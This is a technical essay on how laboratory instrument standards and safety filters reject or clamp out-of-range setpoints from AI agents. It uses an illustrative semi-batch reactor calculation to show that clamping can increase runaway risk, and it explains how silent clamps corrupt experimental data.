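Laboratories often connect equipment from many manufacturers, so the meaning of a reply depends on the standard the devices share. OPC UA, a standard for industrial equipment, has separate codes for rejecting and clamping a value. In the OPC Foundation's *StatusCode* specification, "Bad_OutOfRange" means that the value was out of range, and "Good_Clamped" means the device accepted the value but clamped it.

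The first word of each OPC UA code gives its severity (good, uncertain or bad), and many programs check only that. The two bits that store the severity are the same for "Good_Clamped" as for a plain "Good", so a program that checks only whether a write succeeded will treat a clamped 150 °C as an ordinary success.

This classification fits poorly with the standard's general advice that equipment should return an "uncertain" code if it could not complete an operation as requested but did not fail entirely, which fairly describes a clamp. An "Uncertain_Clamped" code would have made carefully written programs stop and check the result, whereas only programs written to test specifically for "Good_Clamped" detect the clamp.

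The code doesn't include the value that the device applied, so the program has to read the setting back. In OPC UA, the value it reads can carry a marker showing that it is at its upper or lower limit. A program that wrote 150 and then read "120, at upper limit" would have both the applied value and the reason it differs from the request.

The OPC Foundation's rules for writing a value favour rejection. Under its *StatusCodes* for the write operation, equipment "shall" return "Bad_OutOfRange" if a program tries to write a value outside the valid range. "Good_Clamped" appears only in the general list of codes that any operation may use. A manufacturer who wants to clamp can still argue that a value beyond the device's limit is a valid input, which the device then limits, so buyers need to ask whether a product rejects or clamps such values.

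Standards used mainly in laboratories also tend towards rejection, though the calling program doesn't always detect it. SCPI, the text-command language of many bench instruments, defines error −222, "Data out of range", for this case. The instrument puts the error in a queue. A command that only changes a setting returns no reply, so a program that never reads the queue will continue as if the instrument had applied the setting.

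TANGO, a control system used at several European synchrotrons, raises an exception in the calling program when that program tries to write a number outside a setting's configured minimum and maximum. SiLA 2, a standard for connecting laboratory devices, lets a device publish the limits of each parameter. A value outside these limits causes a validation error before the command runs. An agent can avoid the error by reading the limits in advance.

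IVI, a family of standards for test-instrument drivers, allows a driver to "coerce" a value, which means replacing it with one that the instrument can use. This is often closer to rounding than to clamping, as when a voltmeter with fixed measuring ranges uses the next range above the one requested. An IVI driver can keep a list of the values it has coerced, but this feature is off by default in the drivers documented by National Instruments.

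| Software | Out-of-range value | What the caller receives | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPICS analogue output record | Clamped | No notice of the clamp | No limits until someone sets them |
| EPICS motor record | Rejected | A violation flag | Reject |
| PyMeasure | Rejected or clamped | An error, or nothing | The driver's author chooses; the manual recommends rejecting |
| alicatlib | Rejected | An error | Reject |
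| OPC UA | Rejected or clamped | "Bad_OutOfRange" or "Good_Clamped" | The write rules call for rejection |
| SCPI, error −222 | Rejected | An error in a queue | The program must read the queue |
| TANGO | Rejected | An exception | Applies once someone sets limits |
| SiLA 2 | Rejected | A validation error | Applies to limits the device publishes |
| IVI | May be coerced | An optional list of changes | List off in National Instruments drivers |

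### RABIT and the skipped movement

Some newer software checks commands for a whole laboratory instead of a single device. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system at the University of British Columbia's Hein Lab, which automates organic chemistry. RABIT checks the commands in Python scripts that researchers write, but it could check an agent's commands in the same way.

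The laboratory's hotplate could already store a maximum safe temperature, and its scripts contained checks, such as a maximum dose of 10 milligrams. But these checks were scattered through the programs, and a device's own limits can't prevent an accident involving two devices.

RABIT intercepts each command and checks it against eleven general rules and four specific to the laboratory. One general rule is that a value such as temperature or stirring speed must not exceed its threshold. If a command breaks a rule, RABIT halts the whole experiment and alerts the user. The Hein Lab's researchers recommended halting, but Wattoo and colleagues note that it can be dangerous, for example if a robot arm is left holding a volatile substance. The rule checks added about 0.03 seconds per command, or 1.5 percent.

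To test RABIT, a collaborator made 16 potentially unsafe changes to working scripts. It caught 8 at first, 12 after improvements and 13 with a simulator, and it never raised a false alarm.

In one of the tests, the collaborator gave two robot arms positions they couldn't reach. One arm, a Ned2, raised an error and halted. The other, a ViperX, silently rejected the command, RABIT didn't detect the problem, and the script continued.

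Wattoo and colleagues describe how a skipped command can cause a collision. Suppose a programmer sends an arm from A to C through B to avoid an object in between. If a mistake puts B out of reach, the arm skips that step and moves straight from A to C, into the object. Both A and C are permitted positions, and the command that causes the collision is correct. RABIT caught this case when the team replayed it in the simulator, which checks the whole path. Rejecting a command protects the equipment only if the rejection is reported to whatever sends the next command.

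### Systems built for AI agents

PUDA, the system that Ren and colleagues built for agents, scripts and people, returns errors in a form that a language model can read. Each response includes a status, a completion time, an error code or message, and any data. PUDA reports errors instead of hiding them so that the agent can use them to decide its next action.

It is less clear which part of PUDA checks that values are in range. Ren and colleagues first state that PUDA checks a command's name, inputs, input types and permitted ranges before anything reaches the hardware. Later they describe a check of the protocol's structure and of whether the command exists, and they assign range checks to each device's driver. If the drivers check ranges, PUDA's treatment of out-of-range values depends on whoever wrote each driver, as PyMeasure's does. PUDA would accept a driver that clamped 150 °C to 120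 °C and returned a success status, and the agent would receive no error.

The agent may also depend on the driver's developers to tell it the limits. PUDA builds its list of available commands from the names, parameters and written descriptions in the driver's code. If the description of "set temperature" doesn't mention a maximum of 120 °C, the agent may learn of the limit only by exceeding it.

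An agent that receives an error may also send the same bad request again. The Toronto laboratory of Liu and colleagues checks for this and stopped three repeated identical calls during the campaign. The laboratory server issued nine of the campaign's 12 refusals, including these three, before a request went out, and the computer beside the instrument issued the other three. None of the 12 involved a number outside its limits, so the campaign did not test how an agent handles that kind of refusal.

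A check for identical calls would miss an agent that requests 150 °C, then 149, then 148. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that runs optimisation campaigns on a chemistry robot, with software that uses a broader test. The software identifies a fault by the type of error and the device or parameter involved. It ignores the error message, because the volumes and times in it differ each time. Under such a rule, errors for 150 and 149 °C on the same heater would count as one repeated fault. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, a person has to intervene. The software saves the count, so restarting the server doesn't reset it.

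### The Model Hardware Standard

The Model Hardware Standard may affect more laboratories than any of these systems, because several equipment makers are adding support for it. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a driver with simple commands such as "read" and "write". The driver turns users' ordinary-language descriptions of their device into a reference file for the agent. The file lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced".

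Telling an agent the limits in advance should prevent many out-of-bounds requests. But if the limit is 120 °C and the agent requests 150 °C, a driver can either refuse the request or set the temperature to 120 °C. The announcement doesn't specify which the driver does or what reply the agent would receive.

Accounts from the laboratories that tested the standard do not settle whether out-of-range values are rejected or clamped. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, gave an agent control of about $0.7 million of laser equipment "inside human-set safety bounds", a phrase that fits either response. The agent's task was to restore a laser to its exact frequency after a disturbance, and according to Anthropic the controller it developed succeeds 99.3 percent of the time without human help. Clamping would be a natural choice inside a fast control loop like this one, for the reason Dalesio gave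 in 2002, but that does not mean a chemical reactor should use the same rule.

The choice between rejecting and clamping matters more because the agent isn't always present when its commands run. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the agent in each of the four published pilot projects wrote a script that then runs without it. Anthropic describes Claude learning to align a laser by trial and error, then writing a program that does the whole job in one command. If such a script later requests a value outside the limits, an error will normally stop it, and someone will look into it. A clamp will let the script continue, even if the reply includes a notice of the change, unless the agent wrote code to check for that.

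A laboratory that adopts the standard can test how its own equipment treats out-of-range values by sending a value just outside the limit to a simulated or disconnected device and comparing the reply with the setpoint. It would need to repeat the test for each driver and after each update, since two drivers that follow the same standard can treat the value differently.

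## How clamping one value changes the whole experiment

A request to an instrument usually contains several values that a person or program chose together. A clamp changes only the value that is out of bounds, so it can change the relation between that value and the rest. For example, an agent asks a liquid handler to mix 12 mL of solution A with 6 mL of solution B, but the handler may dispense at most 10 mL of any one solution. With clamping, the vessel receives 10 mL of A and 6 mL of B, a ratio of about 1.67:1 instead of the 2:1 the agent wanted.

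If the reaction uses two volumes of A for each volume of B, the requested mixture would have used up both solutions, but the clamped one leaves 1 mL of B unreacted. The leftover B might react with the product or have no effect. The total volume also drops from 18 to 16 mL, which makes any catalyst added in a fixed amount 12.5 percent more concentrated.

Silently clamping a value changes the experiment almost by definition, although the difference can be trivial. When Mooney described a value of 10.0 becoming 9.996, nobody expected the experiment to suffer. The altered experiment can also be more dangerous than the one requested, which is less obvious because a clamp always brings the value back within its limits.

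### Separate limits form a box

A reactor might allow temperatures from 20 to 120 °C and reagent flows from 0 to 10 mL per minute. On a graph of temperature against flow, these limits form a rectangle. With three or more settings, engineers call the allowed region a box. A filter that checks each setting separately accepts every point in the box, including the corner where all the settings are at their maximum.

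The joint safe set contains only the combinations that are safe together. Suppose the reactor's cooling can cope only if

*T* + 10*F* ≤ 120

where *T* is the temperature in °C and *F* is the flow in mL per minute. At 20 °C the pump can run at its full 10 mL per minute, but at 120 °C it must be off. The safe combinations form a triangle that covers half of the rectangle. If three settings shared a limit of this kind, the safe share of the box would be one sixth, and with six settings it would be 1 in 720. Real limits have other shapes, but a box with many settings can easily consist mostly of unsafe combinations.

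A drug manufacturer can find a "proven acceptable range" for each setting by varying it while the others stay fixed. The FDA, the US drug regulator, distinguishes such ranges from a "design space", which covers settings in combination. According to the answers reproduced in *Q. Is the minimal approach accepted by regulators?* (2016), a set of ranges found one at a time does not amount to a design space. The ranges show what happens when only one setting moves, but a clamped request may have several settings near their limits at once.

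A laboratory can avoid the problem by shrinking the box until it fits inside the joint safe set. In the example, the largest box that fits runs from 20 to 70 °C and from 0 to 5 mL per minute. Any combination of values clamped to those limits is safe, but the smaller box excludes half of the safe triangle, including useful conditions such as 100 °C at 2 mL per minute. That loss may be acceptable in a teaching laboratory, but less so in a search for better recipes.

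Clamping a setting to its maximum also won't cause a breach of a joint limit if lowering any setting makes the combination safer. This is true of the limit above, since reducing either *T* or *F* reduces the sum. Clamping can be dangerous when lowering one setting makes another more hazardous. Lowering the temperature in a chemical reactor can do this, because a cooler mixture uses up its reagent more slowly.

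### The reactor at 120 °C instead of 150 °C

The request for 150 °C with reagent added over one hour describes a semi-batch reaction, in which one substance is already in the vessel and the pump gradually adds the other. Chemists often choose this method for reactions that give off heat, because the pump then controls how fast the reaction releases it. This only works if the reagent reacts about as fast as it arrives. Otherwise, unreacted reagent builds up in the vessel and could still release its heat.

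The following calculation uses illustrative numbers that do not describe any particular reaction:

- The reaction consumes the reagent at a rate proportional to the amount still unreacted ("first-order" consumption). The rate constant *k* is 6 per hour at 150 °C.
- The activation energy, which determines how strongly the rate depends on temperature, is 80 kJ/mol.
- The pump delivers the reagent at a constant rate for one hour.
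- If the whole charge of reagent reacted and no heat escaped, the mixture would warm by 150 K. This is the "adiabatic temperature rise".

The Arrhenius equation, the standard formula for the effect of temperature on reaction rates, gives the rate constant at 120 °C. With temperatures in kelvin and the gas constant of 8.314 J/(mol·K),

*k* = 6 × exp[−(80,000/8.314) × (1/393 − 1/423)] ≈ 1.06 per hour

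so a drop of 30 degrees makes the reaction almost six times slower.

Let *n* be the unreacted reagent as a fraction of the full charge and *t* the dosing time in hours. The pump adds 1/*t* of the charge per hour and the reaction removes *kn* per hour, so *n* changes at the rate 1/*t* − *kn*. Starting from an empty feed, the fraction left at the end of dosing is

*n* = (1 − e^(−*kt*)) / (*kt*)

The amount of unreacted reagent is highest at that moment, so it is the worst time for the cooling to fail. The Joint Research Centre's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* warns that unconverted material may then react at an uncontrollable rate. If none of the heat escapes, the temperature climbs to *T* + 150*n*. Process-safety engineers call this the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR. Industria Química explains that even a moderate rise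 can produce an MTSR high enough to start other reactions.

| | Requested | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 °C | 120 °C |
| Dosing time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Rate constant | 6 per hour | 1.06 per hour |
| Unreacted reagent at the end of dosing | 17% | 62% |
| Further rise if cooling fails | 25 K | 93 K |
| Worst temperature | 175 °C | 213 °C |

The clamp lowers the setpoint by 30 degrees but raises the worst-case temperature by 38. If the mixture decomposes violently above 190 °C, the requested run would have stayed below that point even without cooling, despite breaking the setpoint limit. The clamped run obeys the setpoint limit but would exceed 190 °C without cooling.

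The filter may still need to block 150 °C, since the 120 °C limit might protect a seal that fails at 130 °C. It can do that by clamping the temperature to 120 °C or by refusing the command. After a refusal, the reagent stays in the pump and can't accumulate in the reactor.

The result also depends on the assumed reaction. With the same rates, clamping raises the worst temperature only if the full charge could heat the mixture by more than about 67 K. With an activation energy of 40 kJ/mol instead of 80, both runs would have a worst temperature of about 175 °C. If the reaction were ten times faster, almost no reagent would accumulate in either run, and clamping would lower the worst temperature from about 153 to 134 °C. Clamping a reactor's temperature will therefore often be safer than running the original request, but a filter that checks only the temperature can't detect when clamping is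 more dangerous.

A chemist who had to work at 120 °C would probably lengthen the dosing. Bringing the unreacted share back to 17 percent would require dosing for about 5 hours and 40 minutes, and the worst temperature would be 145 °C. Matching the original worst temperature of 175 °C would require about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The clamp leaves the dosing time at one hour because that is within the limits for dosing time.

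### Evidence from real reactions

In *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2018) found that for slow or strongly heat-producing reactions, the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) tends to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the process temperature. The curve has a minimum at an intermediate temperature, so cooling the process below that point makes a failure worse. They tested their criterion for finding the minimum on the reaction of acetic anhydride with water.

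The illustrative reactor has a curve of this kind, with a minimum near 155 °C:

| Process temperature | Unreacted after one hour of dosing | Worst temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 99% | 209 °C |
| 90 °C | 93% | 230 °C |
| 120 °C | 62% | 213 °C |
| 150 °C | 17% | 175 °C |
| 170 °C | 6% | 179 °C |

Measurements on an industrial reaction show how large the accumulation can be. *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate* (Partington and Waldram, 2001) investigates an explosion at a dye factory in Huddersfield, England. The process added nitrosyl sulphuric acid to a dissolved amine over about five hours, at 30 to 40 °C. Partington and Waldram used a one-litre laboratory reactor to measure how much of its heat the reaction released after the feed stopped. The share was about 17 percent at 50 °C, 28 percent at 40 °C and 80 percent at 30 °C, so it nearly tripled from the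 top of the normal temperature range to the bottom.

Another experiment started at 30 °C, the lowest temperature the factory's instructions allowed, with the acid injected into a vessel that retained its heat. The intended reaction warmed the mixture enough to set off a violent decomposition in less than ten minutes. Setting the temperature to the lower limit therefore gave no protection against feeding the acid too fast.

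The explosion happened in June 1996, after several years of more than a hundred batches a year without an incident. When the batch reached 50 °C during the feed, the operators stopped the acid and cooled the vessel too far, then restarted the feed at 25 °C. The mixture fell to about 21 °C and then warmed to 60 °C in roughly an hour. Soon afterwards the reactor burst and its lid flew about 150 metres, but nobody was hurt.

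Partington and Waldram's simulations suggest that the cold alone did not cause the accident. They estimated that about 30 percent of the acid added by then was unreacted, which was not enough to explain the runaway by itself. To reproduce the recorded temperatures, they had to add 34 kilowatts of heat, which may have come from a steam valve that leaked or was left open. AIChE's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018) treats the unreacted acid as energy that made the reactor more vulnerable to any other source of heat. It advises operators that the lower temperature limit can be as critical for safety as the upper one.

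Research by Westerterp at Twente University of Technology supports the same conclusion for slow reactions between two liquids that don't mix. Slight overcooling can let reactants build up and then overheat the vessel. No safety filter clamped a value in any of these cases, so they are evidence only about the chemistry. They show that lowering the temperature without changing the feed can increase the danger, and a filter that clamps only the temperature to a lower value makes that same change.

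When the company rebuilt the Huddersfield plant, it tightened the temperature range and added protections for the feed and the reactor's contents. Pumps metered the acid to prevent a sudden large addition, and load cells weighed what had gone in. If the temperature left its defined limits, the plant would empty the reactor into a tank of quenching liquid before a runaway could develop.

### Moving the whole request with a control barrier function

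A defender of automatic correction can reply that the problem is clamping one setting at a time. If the filter specified which combinations of settings are safe, it could move the whole request to the nearest safe combination, slowing the pump when it lowers the temperature. The *Safe-SDL* framework includes a filter of this type, based on control barrier functions, a method engineers developed for robots and vehicles. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024), for example, uses the method to correct a driving controller.

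A barrier function *h*(*x*) is positive when the laboratory's state *x* is safely inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. For the 120 °C limit, a simple choice is *h* = 120 − *T*. The filter then limits how fast *h* may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant. For the reactor, this means that the temperature may rise no faster than *γ*(120 − *T*). If *γ* is 0.1 per minute, the reactor can warm by 4 °C per minute at 80 °C, by 1 °C per minute at 110 °C, and not at all at 120 °C. A larger *γ* allows a faster approach to the limit but may require a larger correction at the end.

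This is a considerable improvement on limiting the setpoint. The rule applies to the mixture's actual temperature, so if the reaction starts to heat the vessel, the filter has to reduce the heating or add cooling. To do this it needs a model of the laboratory. *Safe-SDL* writes the model as

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *u* is the set of commands, such as heater power and pump speed. The first term, *f*(*x*), describes what happens without any command, including heat from the reaction and heat lost to the room. The second describes the effect of the commands. The method works only if the commands have enough influence on the dangerous quantities. If the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no choice of *u* will hold the temperature.

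If the AI asks for *u*AI, the filter sends the *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*AI‖²

while satisfying the barrier rule for every limit. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the filter minimises a squared distance subject to linear restrictions, and a computer can solve it quickly enough to repeat it many times a second. A safe command passes through unchanged.

A barrier for the accumulated reagent could be *h* = 190 − (*T* + 150*n*), which keeps the worst temperature at or below 190 °C. For the clamped reactor at 120 °C, the simplest such filter would let the pump run at full speed for about 39 minutes and then cut it to roughly half speed. Dosing would finish after about 82 minutes instead of 60, and the worst temperature would be 190 °C instead of 213 °C. Projection can therefore remove the danger that clamping created, if someone has thought of the right barrier. The filter would also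 need an estimate of *n*, which a thermometer can't measure, and for a new reaction the heat of reaction or the rate constant may be unknown.

Some filters also enforce the barrier less strictly than the theory requires. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the filter deployed on the robot relaxes the barrier rule with a "slack variable", which permits violations but adds a penalty for them to the quantity the filter minimises. The filter can then return a command even when none satisfies every rule, but it no longer guarantees safety, so a reactor with such a filter would still need a separate shutdown.

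### The claim to preserve scientific intent

*Safe-SDL* describes the quadratic program as "preserving scientific intent while preventing hazardous outcomes", because the filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. However, the formula measures that change only as the distance between two lists of numbers and has no term for the experiment's purpose. The claim therefore holds only if a small distance means a small change to what the scientist wanted.

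In the framework's own chemistry example, the AI planner chooses the new experiment, rather than projection. The planner asks to inject a catalyst all at once, and a simulation predicts that the mixture would reach 300 °C. The software rejects the command and prompts the planner to add the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes the check. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives no measurements from it, and leaves deployment results to later versions. As an illustration, the example supports rejecting a command and explaining why, because the planner could consider the aim of the synthesis when it revised the plan, whereas a quadratic program would have had only the numbers.

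The limit *T* + 10*F* ≤ 120, where *T* is the temperature in °C and *F* is the flow in mL per minute, gives a clearer test of whether the allowed command closest to a request also preserves its purpose. If an agent requests 100 °C and 4 mL per minute, the sum is 140, and the filter has to lower the temperature, the flow or both to bring it down to 120.

If the software stores the flow in mL per minute, lowering the flow by one unit reduces the sum by 10, while lowering the temperature by one degree reduces it by only 1. The smallest change that meets the limit is therefore almost entirely a change in flow. The filter sends 99.8 °C and 2.02 mL per minute, which halves the flow.

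If the software stores the same flow in microlitres per minute, the request is 100 °C and 4,000 µL per minute, and the limit becomes *T* + 0.01*F* ≤ 120. One degree now counts a hundred times as much toward the limit as one microlitre per minute, so the filter lowers the temperature to 80 °C and leaves the flow practically unchanged. The reactor, the request and the physical limit are the same in both cases, but the programmer's choice of unit determines whether the filter slows the feed or makes the reactor much cooler than the agent requested.

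Zhang and Uhlmann (2020) argue that engineers in robotics and control should not use methods that minimise a squared error if the answer has to be the same in any units. *Safe-SDL*'s formula minimises an unweighted squared difference, so its answer can change with the units whenever a command mixes quantities such as degrees and flow rates.

The usual fix is to divide each setting by its range before measuring the distance. The reactor's temperature range spans 100 degrees and its flow range spans 10 mL per minute, so a change of 10 degrees counts the same as a change of 1 mL per minute. The correction then no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on the ranges, so if the laboratory buys a pump that can reach 20 mL per minute, the filter will correct the same request differently.

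| How the filter measures distance | Temperature sent | Flow sent |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees and mL/min | 99.8 °C | 2.02 mL/min |
| Degrees and µL/min | 80.0 °C | 4.00 mL/min |
| Share of each range, with a 10 mL/min pump | 90 °C | 3.0 mL/min |
| Share of each range, with a 20 mL/min pump | 96 °C | 2.4 mL/min |

All four commands lie exactly on the safety limit, and each is the nearest permitted command by its own measure.

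### Choosing a better measure of distance

A filter can use weights that reflect what matters for the task. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, calculate the weights from a value function, an estimate of how much long-term reward each action will bring. The filter avoids changing the command in directions where a small change would lose a lot of value. They prove that the weighted filter keeps the original safety guarantee, because the weights affect only which safe command it picks. If the value function is exactly quadratic, the filter picks the best safe command. In a simulation, a four-rotor drone stayed closer to its planned path around an obstacle with this filter than with ordinary projection.

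The drone had a known goal and earlier flights from which to learn the value function. A laboratory exploring a new reaction often has neither. It runs the experiment because nobody yet knows how the yield depends on temperature and flow. Choosing good weights for the filter would require that knowledge in advance.

The same dependence appears in other robotics work. *SQ-CBF* (2026) adds a term for the robot's movement in its workspace to the plain distance between commands, so that the arm follows its task more closely. *PoliMop* (2026) describes a planner for mobile robots that searches for the nearest known state using weights on position, velocity and heading. If the weights are unsuitable, the planner may select a state that is close in position but has the wrong velocity or heading.

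Another option is to compare the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. *Optimal directionality compensation in processes with input saturation non-linearities* (Soroush and Valluri, 1999) calculates the permitted input whose effect on the process is closest to that of the original command. For a class of processes in which the inputs act on separate outputs, the result over a short time is the same as clamping. If an agent sets the temperatures of two separate hotplates, for example, clamping one has no effect on the other, so a more elaborate filter would gain nothing. Where the inputs interact, as temperature and feed do in a reactor, the two methods can give different commands. This approach still needs a model of the process and a decision about which outputs matter most.

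### Safe regions with gaps

With projection, a small change in the request leads to a small change in the command if the permitted set is convex, as Markgraf and colleagues assume, but it may not if the set has gaps. For the stirrer that must avoid 500 to 700 revolutions per minute, a request for 599 becomes 500 and a request for 601 becomes 700. An agent that repeats an experiment with a trivial adjustment could get a very different result and attribute the difference to the chemistry.

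The reactor's accumulation limit has a larger gap. With one hour of dosing, the worst temperature stays at or below 190 °C if the process runs below about 40 °C or between about 134 and 186 °C. In the hot region, the reagent reacts nearly as fast as it arrives. In the cold region, almost none of it reacts, but the mixture is cold enough that releasing all the heat would bring it to at most 190 °C. If this were the only limit, clamping would change a request for 86 °C to 40 °C and a request for 88 °C to 134 °C.

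If the setpoint limit of 120 °C also applies, only the cold region remains, so the nearest permitted temperature to 150 °C, with the dosing time fixed, is 40 °C. The pump would fill the reactor with reagent that hardly reacts, yet the run would pass the safety filter. If someone later warmed the full vessel to 120 °C, the temperature could reach 270 °C.

A filter that can also change the dosing time could instead run at 120 °C and spread the dosing over about 1 hour and 41 minutes. Whether it chooses this slower run depends on the units in which the software stores the dosing time. In hours, the slower run is by far the nearer to the request, differing by 30 degrees and 0.7 hours. In seconds, it is about 2,460 units away and the cold run only 110, so the filter would choose the cold run, which leaves the vessel full of unreacted reagent, over a workable experiment.

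### Keeping the proportions

Proportional scaling repairs the example of the two solutions. Instead of cutting only solution A, the filter reduces both volumes by the same factor:

*q* = *b* + *s*(*r* − *b*)

where *r* is the request, *q* is the command sent and *b* is a baseline. The filter chooses the largest factor *s*, up to 1, for which the command is permitted. For volumes the natural baseline is zero. With a cap of 10 mL, *s* is 10/12, and the handler dispenses 10 mL of A and 5 mL of B. The ratio is still 2:1. Control engineers call this "direction preservation", and it is one of the methods that Soroush and Valluri compared with clamping in simulations.

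If only the composition of the recipe matters, scaling both volumes down is better than clamping or ordinary projection, both of which give 10 and 6 mL. But the total falls from 18 to 15 mL, which might leave a probe above the surface of the liquid. If B is a sample and the agent's plan was to test all 6 mL of it, the scaled mixture leaves some untested. And if the handler can't dispense less than 6 mL of B accurately, no scaled version of the request is permitted.

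Scaling also needs a sensible baseline, which temperature lacks. For the request of 100 °C and 4 mL per minute, scaling from zero on the Celsius scale gives 85.7 °C and 3.43 mL per minute. Scaling from zero kelvin gives 81.9 °C and 3.81 mL per minute. Scaling from a reactor's current state of 25 °C with the pump off gives 87.0 °C and 3.30 mL per minute. The last baseline is the easiest to justify, but it makes the command depend on the reactor's state when the request arrived.

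Proportional scaling can make matters worse for the reactor that should run at 150 °C with one hour of dosing. Reducing both numbers by a fifth gives 120 °C and 48 minutes of dosing. The reagent then enters faster while the reaction runs more slowly, leaving 67 percent of the reagent unreacted at the end. The worst temperature is 221 °C, compared with 213 °C for the simple clamp. If the agent had specified the same dosing as a flow rate, reducing the flow by a fifth would have lengthened the dosing to 75 minutes and lowered the worst temperature to 203 °C.

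The ratio worth preserving in this reaction is that of the reaction rate to the feed rate. Guo and colleagues relate the maximum accumulation to a ratio of this kind, the Damköhler number, which is *kt* in the illustrative reactor. It was 6 in the original request, and keeping it at 6 at 120 °C gives the dosing time of 5 hours and 40 minutes. A filter could apply this rule automatically, but only after someone had measured the reaction and decided to hold accumulation constant rather than the length of the run.

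## What a silent clamp does to the experimental record

A clamped run can be safe and still be recorded at the wrong temperature. If the filter lowers a requested 150 °C to 120 °C, the reactor produces a real yield at 120 °C. The record is correct only if the software stores that yield with 120 °C.

### Four values for one setting

A record can hold up to four values for one setting. Suppose an agent requests 150 °C from a reactor with a limit of 119.8 °C, and the reactor stores temperatures in steps of 0.5 °C.

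| Value | Example | Why it can differ from the value above it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by the agent | 150.0 °C | |
| Accepted by the filter | 119.8 °C | The filter clamped it |
| Applied as the setpoint | 120.0 °C | The instrument rounded it, used a limit of its own or lost the command |
| Measured by a sensor | 118.9 °C | The heating was too weak, the reaction gave off heat or the sensor was wrong |

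The log should keep all four values, even though they nearly agree in most runs. A log of requests alone would show 150 °C and nothing that happened afterwards. A log of the request and the measurement would show a difference of 31.1 degrees, but not whether the filter, the instrument or a weak heater caused it.

The accepted and applied values can differ badly. Penkov and colleagues describe a discarded power-supply command for which the accepted value was "on" while the supply stayed off.

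A log of setpoints alone is much better than a log of requests alone, because it pairs the yield with roughly the right temperature. However, it makes 120 °C look like a deliberate choice, and it makes the one-hour dosing time look as if the agent chose it for 120 °C rather than 150 °C. The log also doesn't show which requests were outside the limits, so no one can use it to find a faulty agent. The EPICS output record has the same weakness.

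### A false plateau at 120 °C

Suppose a reaction yields 40 percent at 100 °C and gains half a percentage point for each additional degree. An agent requests runs at six temperatures, and the filter silently clamps any temperature above 120 °C.

| Requested | Setpoint | Yield obtained | Yield at the requested temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 40% | 40% |
| 110 °C | 110 °C | 45% | 45% |
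| 120 °C | 120 °C | 50% | 50% |
| 130 °C | 120 °C | 50% | 55% |
| 140 °C | 120 °C | 50% | 60% |
| 150 °C | 120 °C | 50% | 65% |

If the software records each yield under the requested temperature, the yield appears to climb to 50 percent and stay there. This looks normal because real reactions often level off, for example when the starting material runs out.

A straight-line fit to the same data has the slope

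*b* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

where *x* is the logged temperature, *y* is the yield, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. With the requests as *x*, the averages are 125 °C and 47.5 percent, and the slope is 325/1750, or about 0.19 points per degree instead of 0.5. The fitted line predicts a yield of about 52 percent at 150 °C, where the true figure is 65. With the setpoints as *x*, the same six yields lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.5.

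The clamped reactor can't run at 150 °C anyway, so its owners may lose little. A laboratory whose reactor can reach 150 °C could lose more, because its chemists might consult the table, see no reason to go above 120 °C, and miss 15 points of yield. An optimiser that learns from the table has the same problem.

### Why repeats and later analysis don't help

Repeating the runs doesn't reveal the error, because the filter alters the request in the same way each time. If individual yields scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point, the resulting standard error of the slope is 0.024 for one set of six runs and 0.008 for ten sets. After ten sets, the laboratory would be more confident in the same incorrect slope of 0.19.

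The error does vary if someone changes the limit, as the Toronto researcher did with the number of injections. If the temperature limit rises from 120 to 140 °C halfway through a campaign, experiments requested at 150 °C yield 50 percent before the change and 60 percent after it. The log then contains two yields for what looks like one recipe, and the chemists might waste days looking for a bad batch of reagent.

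Someone who has only the requested temperatures and the yields can't correct the record with any statistical method. A reaction whose yield levels off at 120 °C in a reactor without a clamp would produce the same table as one whose yield keeps rising with temperature in a reactor clamped at 120 °C.

Anyone who knows the rule in force during each run can easily correct the record by replacing every request above 120 °C with 120 °C. But the rule may exist only in a driver or a configuration file, and laboratories update both. Ren and colleagues hope that records from automated laboratories will eventually help train AI models that operate such laboratories. The false entries could then end up in training data used by people who don't know about the limit.

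### What refusals leave out

If the filter refuses the requests for 130, 140 and 150 °C, and the software records no yields for them, three runs remain. Their slope is the correct 0.5, and the table stops at 120 °C. The gap is preferable to the false plateau because a reader can see that the data don't cover 150 °C.

Refused commands still need a log entry. Without one, a later user of the data can't tell whether higher temperatures are missing because the filter blocked them, the agent never requested them, or the campaign ended early.

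The missing information is harder to notice when the limit involves two settings. Suppose an agent spreads its requests evenly over temperatures (*T*) from 20 to 120 °C and flows (*F*) from 0 to 10 mL per minute, and the filter refuses any request where *T* + 10*F* exceeds 120. The remaining runs include high temperatures only with low flows. Temperature and flow have a correlation of about −0.5 in these runs, although the agent chose them independently. Someone who didn't know about the refusals might mistake the pattern for the agent's strategy.

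A silent refusal can do more damage than a silent clamp. The reactor keeps its previous setpoint, and if the experiment goes ahead, the software files the yield under the refused temperature. When the six requests arrive in rising order, the last three all run at 120 °C, so the record is identical to the clamped one. Suppose instead that they arrive in the order 100, 150, 110, 140, 120 and 130 °C:

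| Requested, in order of arrival | Setpoint | Yield filed under the request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 40% |
| 150 °C (refused) | 100 °C | 40% |
| 110 °C | 110 °C | 45% |
| 140 °C (refused) | 110 °C | 45% |
| 120 °C | 120 °C | 50% |
| 130 °C (refused) | 120 °C | 50% |

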